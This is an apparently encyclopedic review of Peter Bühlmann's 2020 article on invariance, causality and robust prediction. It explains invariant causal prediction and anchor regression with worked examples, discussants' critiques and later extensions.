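# Peter Bühlmann's "Invariance, Causality and Robustness" (Statistical Science, 2020)

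## The lecture and its claim that causal models predict most safely

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2020), by Peter Bühlmann, a professor of statistics at ETH Zurich, connects causal inference and prediction, which statisticians usually treat separately. Causal inference means finding out what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another, while prediction needs only a good guess at a quantity from whatever else is known. Bühlmann argues that the two problems are linked when a prediction has to work under changing conditions. If the conditions can change enough, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is the causal one.

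The article is the written version of the Neyman Lecture that Bühlmann gave in Vilnius on 3 July 2018, at the annual meeting of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. The lecture is named after Jerzy Neyman, who wrote about field trials of plant varieties in 1923. In a preview of his talk for the IMS Bulletin (2018), Bühlmann credited Neyman with what seems to be the first formal account of causal effects as "potential outcomes", such as the yield a plot would have given if a different variety had been planted there. Bühlmann posted a preprint in December 2018, and *Statistical Science* published the article in August 2020.

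Most of the article reviews Bühlmann's joint work. In 2016, he, Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen published invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for causes by testing which relations stay stable. With Dominik Rothenhäusler, they then developed anchor regression, a version of least squares that protects against shifts of limited size. Only Section 5, which extends anchor regression to nonlinear models, was new. The journal printed the article with comments by the statisticians Vanessa Didelez and Stefan Wager. According to Bühlmann's *Rejoinder* (2020), Didelez wrote mostly about anchor regression, and Wager about whether findings carry over from one population to another.

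Bühlmann still regards randomised experiments as the gold standard. He describes methods for other kinds of data as "geared towards causality", meaning that they may miss the true effects but still give more useful answers than an ordinary regression.

### Prediction when conditions change

Regression predicts a response Y from a list of predictors X. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the predictors, and the statistician has to find the weights, or coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error on the data at hand. With enough data, these coefficients are hard to improve on among linear predictors, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

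One of Bühlmann's examples shows how easily this proviso fails. The response is how long the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* takes to flower, and the predictors are the activity levels of 21,326 of its genes. Biologists want to know how knocking out a single gene would change flowering time, but all the data come from plants with no genes knocked out. A gene's activity may be associated with early flowering because the gene causes it or because a third factor affects both. Least squares uses the gene in either case, but knocking it out changes flowering time only if the gene has an effect. Bühlmann adds that a prediction that gets the true effects wrong can still be useful if it beats standard regression, because a laboratory could use it to decide which experiments to run first.

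Bühlmann describes changing conditions by dividing data into environments, each a known group of data collected under one set of conditions. If the data come from ten countries and each record is labeled with its country, the set of observed environments, E, has ten members. The predictor has to work in a larger set, F, which might contain those ten and every other country. With economic data collected over time, E could be the blocks of years so far, and F would also include the future.

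Bühlmann judges a linear predictor by its worst-case risk, the largest expected squared error over all environments in F. The task is to find the coefficients b that solve

min over b of max over e in F of the mean of (Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²

where the superscript e marks data from environment e. This is a pessimist's criterion: a predictor that does well in nine countries and terribly in the tenth gets the score of the tenth. And since nobody has data from the part of F that lies outside E, the problem has no answer until one says how the unseen environments may differ from the seen ones.

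### What an environment may change

That is where causal assumptions come in. A structural equation model is a set of equations, each of which says how one variable arises from its direct causes and some noise. Bühlmann needs only the equation for the response:

Y ← f(causal parents of Y, noise)

The causal parents are the variables that appear as direct causes in this equation. He writes an arrow because changing a parent changes Y, but forcing Y to a new value does not change the parents. The predictors may have almost any joint distribution.

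The noise must be independent of the parents, which rules out hidden confounders, unobserved variables that influence both the predictors and the response. In the plant example, temperature would be a hidden confounder if it affected both gene activity and flowering and nobody had recorded it. Bühlmann later allows hidden confounders when he discusses anchor regression.

Bühlmann then puts two conditions on the environments in F. They must not act on Y directly, and they must not change the mechanism that leads from X to Y. Suppose we predict household spending from income, and the environments are countries. Incomes may differ between countries by any amount, but a given income has to produce the same spending everywhere, apart from noise. A sales tax in one country that cut spending at every income would break the conditions. Changes in the distribution of X are allowed, and the more of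 them the data contain, the better the chance of finding the causes.

### Why the causal coefficients win

The central claim is that, over the set F of all environments that meet these two conditions, the coefficients with the smallest worst-case risk are the causal ones. In the linear case the argument takes a few lines. Let Y = Xβ + ε, where ε is the noise and β is zero for every predictor that is not a parent of Y. Somebody who predicts with coefficients b makes the error

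Y − Xb = X(β − b) + ε

If b equals β, the term with X drops out, and the expected squared error is the variance of the noise in every environment. If b differs from β in any component, then in an environment where somebody sets the predictors to fixed values x, the expected squared error is (x(β − b))² plus the noise variance. This grows without limit as x moves further out in a suitable direction. So only the causal coefficients have a finite worst-case expected squared error.

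Bühlmann introduces the claim loosely, "for the purpose of easier understanding". In *Anchor regression* (2019), Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues specify that F must contain all interventions on subsets of the variables other than Y. They cite *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) by Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, which proves that predicting from an invariant set is optimal in an adversarial setting. Rothenhäusler and his co-authors also point out that the causal coefficients can never beat least squares on the training distribution and usually do worse, sometimes by a wide margin.

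A small example has both the price and the protection in it. There are two observed environments. A predictor X1 has mean zero in both, with variance 1 in one and variance 4 in the other. The remaining variables follow the same equations throughout:

Y = X1 + ε
X2 = Y + η

The noise terms ε and η are independent and standard normal. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2.

Predicting Y by X1 leaves ε as the error, with a mean square of 1. Least squares with both predictors gives (X1 + X2)/2, which equals X1 + (ε + η)/2. The error is then (ε − η)/2, with a mean square of 0.5. The effect X2 carries information about ε that the cause X1 lacks. Using X2 halves the mean squared error in both environments, and nothing in the data gives a reason to distrust it.

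If a new environment adds 10 to X2, say because somebody has recalibrated the instrument that measures it, Y does not change. But the prediction from both variables rises by 5, and its mean squared error rises to 0.5 + 25 = 25.5, while the prediction from X1 alone still has an error of 1. If the shift were 100, the two errors would be 2,500.5 and 1.

When the change is small, the non-causal predictor that uses both variables is still better, even in the new environment. If that environment adds an amount c to X2, the two-variable predictor has error 0.5 + c²/4, which exceeds the causal predictor's error of 1 only once c is larger than about 1.4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues observe that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large, and they propose anchor regression to protect against perturbations of limited size.

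### What Proposition 3.1 does and does not establish

Bühlmann refers readers to Section 3.1 of the article for a precise description of the claim, but the formal result there, Proposition 3.1, is a weaker one about invariance. A set of predictors is invariant if the distribution of Y given those predictors is the same in every environment. The proposition is that the causal parents are invariant over F whenever the environments in F do not change the equation for Y. Bühlmann rightly calls the proof trivial, since given the values of the parents, the distribution of Y depends only on the function f and the distribution of the noise, and neither depends on the environment.

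This implies nothing about prediction error, or about whether other sets are also invariant. In the example, X2 alone is not invariant, because the least-squares slope of Y on X2 is 2/3 where X1 has variance 1 and 5/6 where it has variance 4. But X1 and X2 together are invariant across the two observed environments, since Y given both has mean (X1 + X2)/2 and variance 0.5 in each. If F contained only those two environments, Proposition 3.1 would still hold for X1, but the causal predictor would have a worst-case error of 1, compared with 0.5 for the predictor that uses both variables. The causal predictor does better only if F also contains an environment that interferes with X2. The argument that the causal coefficients are optimal therefore requires a wide enough range of environments in F as well as invariance of the parents.

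The step from causes to invariance is also old. Bühlmann traces it to a 1943 paper by Trygve Haavelmo, the Norwegian economist who received the Nobel Prize in 1989. The reverse step, which he presents as recent, is to look for invariant relations in varied data and infer causes from them.

### How much F has to contain

In practice, F rarely includes arbitrary changes to every predictor. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, worked out what happens when only some predictors can be changed. One of their examples is an insurer who sets premiums with a formula that customers can probe. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted chance of a claim and the real one, but picking a car of another colour may lower only the prediction. Customers cannot lower the prediction alone if the formula is based on the causal parents of Y. When the noise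 is additive and independent of the parents, the formula's expected squared error equals the noise variance under every intervention the customers can make. Without additive noise, the error may change, because Y can be harder to predict at some values of the parents than at others.

The parents are not always the best choice, however. The authors prove that a set called the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every allowed environment. It consists of the parents, the direct effects of Y that interventions cannot reach (either directly or through another effect of Y), and the other direct causes of those effects. If nobody could intervene on X2 in the example above, the stable blanket would be X1 and X2, and the error would stay at 0.5 in every allowed environment.

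One of their counterexamples shows that even the stable blanket can predict less safely than another set of predictors. Y is a fair coin toss and none of the predictors causes it, so the causal prediction is always one half, with a mean squared error of 0.25. An adversary controls X2 and may let it depend on Y. X1 copies Y exactly when X2 is 0, and with a chance p of a mistake when X2 is 1, where p is below one half. The stable blanket is empty because X1 is downstream of a variable the adversary controls, so it also gives a prediction of one half. But a predictor that uses X1 can have an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if p is 0.1, because the adversary cannot raise the chance of a mistake above p. This advantage would disappear under Bühlmann's full set F, which also allows interventions that set X1 directly.

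Bühlmann is right that causal models predict most safely for the F he defines, but that F includes very severe perturbations. If the perturbations cannot reach some effects of Y, a predictor can use those effects without any loss.

### Two other kinds of robustness

Statisticians had long used "robust" mostly for methods that limit the influence of outliers. In that classical sense, which Bühlmann associates with Peter Huber's work from 1964 on, the problem is in the data used to fit the model. Bühlmann is concerned instead with new data that come from a different distribution, and the training data may be sound. He even wants the training data to be heterogeneous. In the IMS Bulletin he called heterogeneity a "real friend", because one can see what stays stable only if something else varies.

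His approach has more in common with methods that also minimise a worst-case risk, taken over every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. These methods often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, adding 10 to X2 produces a distribution at distance 10, and so does adding 10 to Y while leaving X1 and X2 unchanged. The causal predictor has an error of 101 after the shift in Y. A method that guards against every distribution within distance 10 has to account for both shifts.

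Bühlmann's F excludes the change to Y, because he assumes that environments do not act on the response, and it includes changes to X2 of any size. This gives unlimited protection in some directions and none in others, and the protection depends on the assumption about Y. Announcing his 2024 Wald Lecture, *Invariance in multiple data distributions*, he described the difference between the two approaches as "partially understood" and expected much from invariance when the variety in the observed data spans the new situation.

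## Invariant causal prediction: finding causes by testing for stability

If the causal parents of Y are invariant, a set of predictors that is not invariant cannot be the set of parents. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this observation into a method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). Bühlmann suggests that nobody had tried this earlier because identifying stable relations requires large and varied data.

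### The procedure

The user supplies data divided into environments and chooses an error rate α, such as 5%. The user does not have to know which variables differ between the environments, or why. ICP then has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that S is invariant across the observed environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at level α.
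3. Report the variables that belong to every subset kept.

When the equation for Y is linear with Gaussian noise, the hypothesis for a set S is that

Yᵉ = Xᵉ_S β_S + εᵉ_S

with the same coefficients β_S and the same error distribution in every environment, and with errors independent of the predictors in S. Peters and his co-authors use the Chow test, which dates from 1960. It fits a regression to the data from all environments but one, predicts Y in the one left out, and checks whether the errors there are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments.

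The example with X1, Y and X2 has four subsets to test. X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and the variance of X1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the regressions come out as follows:

| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | No |
| X2 | coefficient 2/3, error variance 2/3 | coefficient 5/6, error variance 5/6 | No |
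| X1 | coefficient 1, error variance 1 | the same | Yes |
| X1 and X2 | coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | the same | Yes |

Two sets pass, and the data can't be used to tell which is the set of parents. X1 is in both, so it is a parent either way. X2 is in only one, so ICP leaves it out and reports X1. A rule that picked the passing set with the smallest error would choose the pair and wrongly call X2 a cause of Y.

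The pair passes only because neither environment interferes with X2. It would fail in a third environment that shifted X2, but no test can reject it until someone observes such an environment.

Philip Dawid of Cambridge raised this problem in the discussion that the journal printed in 2016 with the final version, *Causal Inference by using Invariant Prediction*. In his example, Y has two direct causes, and a third variable affects Y only through the second. In the two observed environments, the pair of direct causes passes the test, and so does the first direct cause paired with the third variable. If someone intervened on the second direct cause, only the pair of direct causes would stay invariant. Dawid saw no reason to assume that an invariance found in the observed environments would persist in a new one.

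The reply was a more general theorem. If a set of predictors is invariant over a larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, then with probability at least 1 − α, ICP reports only members of that set. This makes the output meaningful, but not necessarily safe to use for prediction. In Dawid's example, ICP can report at most the first cause, and a prediction from that cause alone would go wrong once somebody changed the second. The predictor with the smallest worst-case risk needs all the parents, and ICP guarantees only that the variables it reports are among them.

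### The guarantee

Suppose that the environments leave the equation for Y unchanged, that there are no hidden confounders, and that the test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α. Then, writing Ŝ for the reported set and pa(Y) for the parents,

P(Ŝ ⊆ pa(Y)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof uses the fact that the set of true parents is invariant, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. If the test keeps it, any variable common to all the kept sets must be a parent, because that set is one of them. With p predictors there are 2ᵖ tests, but they need no multiple-testing correction, since the method can select a non-parent only if the test rejects the set of true parents.

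The guarantee holds even if the environments barely differ. If they do not differ at all, the empty set is invariant. When the empty set passes the test, no variable is common to all passing sets, so ICP returns no variables, which is correct but uninformative.

Peters and colleagues checked the error rate on 100 kinds of simulated system, with 1,000 data sets for each. ICP kept the chance of a false selection within 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some of the systems. ICP did less well at finding the complete set of parents. It had the highest success rate in 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

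### Low power

ICP finds a cause only if the test rejects every set that lacks it. In the example, ICP reports X1 only if the test rejects both the empty set and X2 alone. With 20 observations per environment, a test at the 5% level would reject the empty set about half the time, by detecting the difference between the variances of Y, 2 and 5. It would reject X2 alone only about one time in five, by detecting the difference between the slopes, 2/3 and 5/6. With 100 observations per environment, it would detect the difference in slopes about three times in four. If X1 alone and X2 alone both pass, they have no variable in common, so ICP reports no causes.

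More data cannot help ICP find the parents of Y if the interventions act on the wrong variables. Peters and his co-authors prove that ICP can recover all the parents in a linear Gaussian system if, for every predictor, there is an environment with an intervention on that predictor alone that changes its mean or variance. One environment that disturbs the noise of all the predictors at once can also be enough. In some systems, so can a single intervention on one well-placed parent. An intervention on an effect of Y can only rule that effect out as a cause. Peter Thwaites of Leeds asked in the discussion how likely such interventions are to include the ones needed when, as the authors assume, nobody knows what the interventions were. The authors replied, correctly, that the guarantee against false selections covers any intervention that doesn't act directly on Y. But Thwaites had asked about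 finding the parents, and they agreed that this needed more work.

Two papers from late 2026 treat power as an open problem. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* describes ICP as having limited power at moderate sample sizes, and finds the same weakness in a 2022 alternative that tests variables one at a time. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* extends invariance testing to nonlinear relations. Its margin condition requires every non-invariant set to be far enough from invariance that estimation error does not hide the difference. In its simulations with eight predictors and a sample size of 1,000, sets that contained the parents plus other variables passed, as the theory predicted, so a passing set may well include variables that are not causes.

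### Hidden confounders, selection and unknown environments

With hidden confounders, ICP may report an indirect cause instead of a direct one. Suppose training raises skill, skill raises wages, and unmeasured motivation raises both skill and wages. The environments differ in how much training people receive. Among people with equal skill, those with less training tend to be more motivated, so the relation between skill and wages shifts across environments. Skill alone fails the test, but training passes, both alone and together with skill. ICP therefore reports training, which affects wages only through skill.

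Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the reported variables are still ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of Y. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise because two effects cancel by chance. An indirect cause may be just as useful to someone choosing an intervention.

Selection is a more serious problem. Linbo Wang, Shizhe Chen and Ali Shojaie pointed out in the discussion that ICP can report a variable that has no effect on Y if both that variable and Y influence which cases enter the data. Suppose the data contain only hospital patients, and two unrelated illnesses each make admission more likely. The illnesses are then associated among the patients, and if one of them is more common in some environments than in others, ICP may report it as a cause of the other. The authors accepted the point, adding that predictions remain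 valid if the same selection operates in every environment, but that conclusions about new interventions on the reported variable may not.

Sometimes the data are not already divided into environments, and the analyst has to construct them. The guarantee still holds if the analyst divides the data by something that Y does not influence. Blocks of time are a common choice. In a study of who finishes college, the analyst might be able to divide people by how far they lived from a college as children, but not by their later income, because a degree affects income.

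Peters and his co-authors tried the first of these on records of 4,739 American school pupils, split by whether the nearest four-year college was within 10 miles. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. The 90% confidence intervals excluded zero for only two variables. A higher test score raised a pupil's chance of a bachelor's degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton objected that parents who value education may choose to live near a college, in which case dividing the pupils by distance would be a problem. Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard found the result about test scores "hardly surprising" and challenged the field to produce a social-science application that was neither trivial nor absurd. Peters and his co-authors supported the challenge in their reply but offered no example that met it.

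### The cost of testing every subset

Ten predictors have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two passing sets have no variable in common, because the answer must then be empty. But it may have to test every subset to establish a nonempty answer.

With many predictors, Bühlmann recommends first running a regression on the pooled data, for example with the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. ICP then searches only the remaining variables. This is safe only if the screening keeps all the parents. If it drops a parent with probability at most α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. A dropped parent acts like a hidden variable in the later tests.

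### The yeast experiment

Peters and colleagues used gene deletions in yeast to compare ICP's answers with experiments. The data contain the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment, and all the deletion strains together formed the other. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the response and looked for its causes among the rest, leaving out any strain that lacked the response gene.

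For each response, they selected ten candidate causes by boosting, a method that builds a regression in small steps, and tested sets of up to three. They divided the deletion strains into three parts, fitted the model on two, and used the third for checking. They checked each ICP claim that gene A was a cause of gene B against the strain without A, which they had left out of the fit. They counted the claim as correct if B's activity in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of randomly chosen pairs met this standard.

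ICP produced eight significant findings, and six were correct. Random guessing would give four or fewer correct in 99.9% of cases. Four competing methods, two based on causal graphs and two on correlations, each had at most two correct pairs among their eight highest-ranked. Bühlmann also reports a later analysis that ranked ICP's findings by how consistently they appeared in repeated subsamples. The first five were all true strong effects, as were seven of the first nine. The competitors did no better than guessing, except for one method that is also based on invariance and allows for hidden variables.

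Six out of eight is far above chance, but it depends on some choices in the analysis, which excluded any response gene for which no set of predictors fitted well. Relaxing that requirement gave 21 claims, of which nine were correct. That is still well above 9.2%, but most of the claims were wrong. The check also shows only that deleting A changes B, so an indirect cause would pass it.

ICP found very few effects. The data covered about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, so if 9.2% of them met the standard, there were more than 800,000 effects to find. Many of these must be indirect, and the authors kept only results that identified a single cause, so ICP was bound to miss most of them. The experiment supports using ICP to pick a few promising candidates for the laboratory, but gives hardly any support for using it to map the causes of gene activity.

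### When an environment acts on Y

The results were worse on a smaller dataset on signalling between 11 proteins. Qingyuan Zhao, Charles Zheng, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani of Stanford ran the authors' software on it for the discussion. For nine of the proteins, no set of predictors passed the test. ICP produced three causal links in all, only one of which matched a known link, whereas the original 2005 analysis had recovered 15 known links. The Stanford group thought the linear model was probably too restrictive.

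The authors suspected that some interventions had acted directly on the response, Y. When an environment changes Y directly, even the true parents fail the test. Under faithfulness and with enough data, every other set fails too, and ICP identifies no causes. The authors proposed comparing the environments two at a time and combining the results, with a correction for the number of comparisons, so that an intervention on Y in one environment would affect only the pairs that include it. They reported that the results agreed reasonably well with the 2005 network.

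Bühlmann counts the empty answer as a form of robustness because it avoids false claims. Niels Richard Hansen of Copenhagen found it unattractive. He expected any model of gene activity to be at best approximately invariant, since gene activity is a process in time, and a single environment that breaks invariance can make ICP discard a nearly correct model. He asked for a method that could find approximately invariant models in a well-defined way, and Bühlmann cites approximate invariance as one reason for turning to anchor regression.

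## Anchor regression: protection against shifts of limited size

Whereas ICP either accepts or rejects a set of predictors, anchor regression produces one set of coefficients and uses a weight γ to control how strongly it penalizes errors that differ between environments. The environments may act on Y and hidden confounders as well as on X, but the coefficients then no longer estimate causal effects.

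### Instrumental variables

Anchor regression builds on instrumental variables, an older method for dealing with hidden confounders. In the earlier example, unmeasured motivation raises both skill and wages, so a regression of wages on skill overstates the effect of skill. Suppose a lottery decides who gets a place on a training course. Winners and losers are equally motivated on average, but the winners end up more skilled. If winning affects wages only through skill, the effect of skill is the difference in average wages between the two groups divided by the difference in average skill. The lottery is an instrumental variable because it affects wages (Y) only through skill (X) and is unrelated to the hidden confounders.

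Two-stage least squares, which the economist Henri Theil introduced in 1953, extends this idea to several predictors. The first stage predicts X from the instruments, and the second regresses Y on those predictions. The predictions contain only the variation in X that comes from the instruments, so the confounders no longer distort the result. The method needs at least as many instruments as predictors.

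The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects Y only through the predictor. If the course also gave winners a reference letter that raised their wages directly, the two-stage least squares estimate of skill's effect would wrongly include the letter's effect. With one instrument and one predictor, this error could not be detected from the data.

### From instruments to anchors

Bühlmann drops that assumption. An anchor variable A is an observed variable that nothing else in the system influences, but A itself may influence X, Y and the hidden confounders H. It can be a set of group labels, such as hospitals or years, or a continuous measurement. The equation for the response is

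Y = Xβ + Hα + Aξ + noise

In general, β cannot be identified if A affects Y directly or affects H. Anchor regression instead looks for the coefficients b that minimise

mean of (part of the error that A does not explain)² + γ × mean of (part that A explains)²

The error is Y − Xb, and the part that A explains is the prediction from a linear regression of the error on A. When the anchors are group labels, this prediction is the average error in each group.

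At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so anchor regression is the same as least squares. At γ = 0 only the unexplained part counts, so X gets the same coefficients as in a regression that adjusts for A by including it as an extra predictor. As γ goes to infinity, the result approaches two-stage least squares.

Anchor regression is easy to compute. The analyst splits each column of the data into the part that A predicts and the remainder, multiplies the first part by √γ, adds the two back together and runs least squares. With many predictors, the lasso can replace least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificially perturbed and warn that the usual p-values and confidence intervals are not valid for them. The anchors are needed only for training, since prediction uses X alone.

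For two environments, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) writes the objective as

mean squared error + (γ − 1) × (n₁n₂/n²) × (difference between the average errors)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes and n is their sum. Only averages enter the penalty, which can be a serious limitation. In the earlier example where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the variance of X1 differed between the environments, but every variable had mean zero in both. The average error is then zero in both environments whatever the coefficients are, so anchor regression with environment labels gives the least-squares answer for every γ. ICP can pick out X1 from the same data, because it also tests for differences in variance.

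### Why the objective is a worst-case error

A shift perturbation adds an amount to some of the variables without changing the equations, so a shift in X also changes whatever X causes. Theorem 4.1 in Bühlmann's article, from earlier work with Rothenhäusler, applies to new data in which such a shift replaces the contribution of the anchors. For any coefficients b, the anchor regression objective equals the largest expected squared error over a certain class of these shifts.

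The class includes only shifts in directions in which the anchors moved the system during training. The mean square of the shifts in any of those directions can be at most γ times what it was in training, so a γ of 4 covers shifts up to twice as large as those in the data.

The proof relies on linearity, which makes the error Y − Xb the sum of a noise part and an anchor part. A shift leaves the noise part, which A does not explain, unchanged. It replaces the anchor part with one whose mean square is at most γ times as large, and multiplying every anchor value by √γ reaches this worst case. Since the objective equals the worst-case error for every b, the coefficients that minimise the objective on the training distribution also minimise the worst-case error on the shifted data. With a finite sample, this holds only approximately.

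Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a valid instrument. A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. If someone predicts with the coefficient 1 + d, the error is

−dA + (2 − d)H − d × (noise in X) + (noise in Y)

A explains only the first term, so the objective is (2 − d)² + d² + 1 + γd². It is smallest at d = 2/(2 + γ), so the anchor regression coefficient is 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

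Now suppose that in new data a fixed shift t takes the place of A in the equation for X. The mean squared error becomes (2 − d)² + d² + 1 + t²d²:

| γ | Coefficient | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adjusting for A) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Infinity (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

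The causal coefficient has the same error for every shift, but that error is large because the coefficient doesn't use the information X carries about H. At t = 1.8, γ = 5 has the lowest error of the four. Its guarantee covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, where its error is 4.43, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient and 5.44 for least squares. Its error stays below that of the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.5. For shifts below about 1.5, least squares has a lower error than γ = 5.

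### Shifts in other directions

The causal coefficient looks safe in this example because the shift is applied to X. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden confounder instead, the causal coefficient predicted worse than least squares, anchor regression with γ = 5 and adjustment for A, whatever the size of the shift.

A small change to the example shows why. Let A act on H instead of X, so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise, with the equation for Y as before. After a shift t in H, the causal coefficient has a mean squared error of 5 + 4t², which is 105 at t = 5. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a coefficient of 2.71 and an error of 6.06 at t = 5. As γ grows, the coefficient approaches 3, because a one-unit rise in H raises X by one and Y by three. This limit is far from the causal effect, but it is the right coefficient for predicting Y when H shifts.

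The analyst does not have to know which variables the anchors act on. Rothenhäusler and his co-authors give the example of gene activity measured in several experimental batches, where the batch may affect the predictor gene, the response gene or an unmeasured gene that regulates both. Anchor regression uses the same formula in all three cases. But it offers no special protection against shifts in a direction in which the training data never moved, however high γ is.

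The class of shifts is also symmetric, which can be wasteful because someone who expects hotter summers doesn't need protection against colder ones. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) lets the user specify a set of shifts that is not centred on the training average, and contains anchor regression as a special case. It also covers anchors that are not measured directly, if the data contain proxies for them. With two such proxies, the method can identify the worst-case loss for the chosen set.

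### Didelez on bias and kinds of intervention

According to Bühlmann's rejoinder, Didelez began with the practical question of whether to adjust for A, use it as an instrument or leave it out. Anchor regression includes all three options, but which is best for estimating a causal effect depends on what A is. Adjusting for A is standard practice if it is a common cause of X and Y, but can worsen the bias from hidden confounders if A is an instrument or close to one. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins study this effect in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017), which Didelez cites.

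In the worked example with the valid instrument, the causal coefficient is 1, least squares gives 1.67 and adjusting for A gives 2, so adjustment raises the bias from 0.67 to 1. The variance of X is 3, with one unit each from A, the confounder H and the noise. Adjusting for A removes a unit that is unrelated to H, so H's share of the variance rises from a third to a half.

Bühlmann agreed and added that applied statisticians, in genetics for example, often adjust for the first few principal components of X, the combinations of predictors that vary most. This can remove confounding if the hidden variables affect most of the predictors. The calculation is anchor regression with γ = 0 and the principal components as anchors. But Theorem 4.1 does not apply, because these components are computed from X and so are not external to the system.

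Didelez also pointed out that a shift differs from an intervention that replaces an equation. In the example, a shift adds t to X, and X still depends on H. If somebody instead sets X to a fixed value x, X no longer depends on H. The error with coefficient 1 + d becomes 5 + d²x², so the causal coefficient (d = 0) is best for every nonzero x. The advantage of a finite γ in the table therefore depends on the hidden confounder still acting on X in the new data.

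Bühlmann accepted this too, and said that one has to ask which kind of intervention is a reasonable approximation in a given application. He noted that ICP works for a larger class of interventions, but only if none of them acts directly on Y. A shift seems a fair description when a hospital's patients are somewhat older than those in the training data, but it is not one when a doctor sets every patient's dose by a fixed protocol.

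### Choosing γ

In the rejoinder, Bühlmann concedes that he has "no fully satisfactory proposal yet" for choosing γ. If the anchors are external, he suggests setting γ to the expected strength of future shifts relative to those in the data. Alternatively, one can leave out each environment in turn, predict it from the others, and pick the γ with the smallest worst-case error. He adds that this assumes the new environment will be within the range of the old ones.

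That assumption matters most when one expects large shifts, which is when one would want anchor regression. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), by Malte Londschien, Bühlmann and two colleagues, reports that choosing γ by leaving out one environment at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4. Such values were reasonable for the core group of datasets but too small for those that differed more from the training data. Choosing γ from prior knowledge was not straightforward either, because the best value also depended on how much ordinary regularisation the model used.

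γ also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. Suppose that X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The expected squared error given A then depends on the value of A. It is the square of the conditional mean error, which is Gaussian as A varies, plus a constant variance. Its quantiles therefore follow from those of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor regression objective equals the α-quantile of this expected squared error when γ is the α-quantile of that chi-squared distribution.

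Minimising the 95% quantile therefore requires γ = 3.84, while γ = 7 corresponds to the 99.18% quantile. Least squares, with γ = 1, minimises roughly the 68% quantile. A quantile may be easier to choose than a shift strength, but its exact match with γ depends on the Gaussian assumption.

Bühlmann used γ = 7 in a simulation with ten predictors, one hidden confounder and two anchors. One anchor also affected Y directly, so it was not a valid instrument. He trained on 300 observations and multiplied the anchors by √10 in the test data, which made the shifts somewhat stronger than γ = 7 protects against. Over 100 runs, anchor regression predicted substantially better than least squares, though it would have predicted slightly worse without the extra shifts.

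Small environments limit the protection. The average error in a group of ten observations differs from zero partly by chance, and this noise enters the penalty as if it were a shift. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) calculates that, for groups of equal size, the effective γ cannot exceed the number of observations per group, however large a value the analyst enters.

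### Finite γ with valid instruments

Bühlmann answered the concern about bias by saying that variance matters too. Even with valid instruments, two-stage least squares can have a very large or infinite variance. A fairly large but finite γ usually adds a little bias and removes much of the variance, so the estimate of the causal effect can be closer to the truth on average.

Econometricians had used the formula behind anchor regression for decades. In 1958 Theil introduced K-class estimators, a family with a parameter κ that gives least squares at κ = 0 and two-stage least squares at κ = 1. Anchor regression is the member with γ = 1/(1 − κ), so γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, prove that a K-class estimator with a fixed κ below 1 minimises the worst-case prediction error over interventions of bounded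 strength on the anchors. Economists had generally wanted κ to approach 1 as the sample grew, so that the estimate would converge to the causal effect, but the theorem gives a reason to keep κ fixed if the aim is prediction.

Jakobsen and Peters also propose choosing the weight from the data. Their estimator, PULSE, starts from least squares and raises the weight only until a test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the errors are uncorrelated with A. When the instruments are weak, the test rarely rejects, so PULSE stays close to least squares. In simulations, its estimates varied less than those of two-stage least squares, and it beat other estimators in several settings with weak instruments.

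But PULSE solves a different problem from Bühlmann's. With valid instruments, it converges to the causal coefficient as the sample grows. The right γ for prediction depends on how far future conditions will shift, which cannot be determined from training data, however large the sample.
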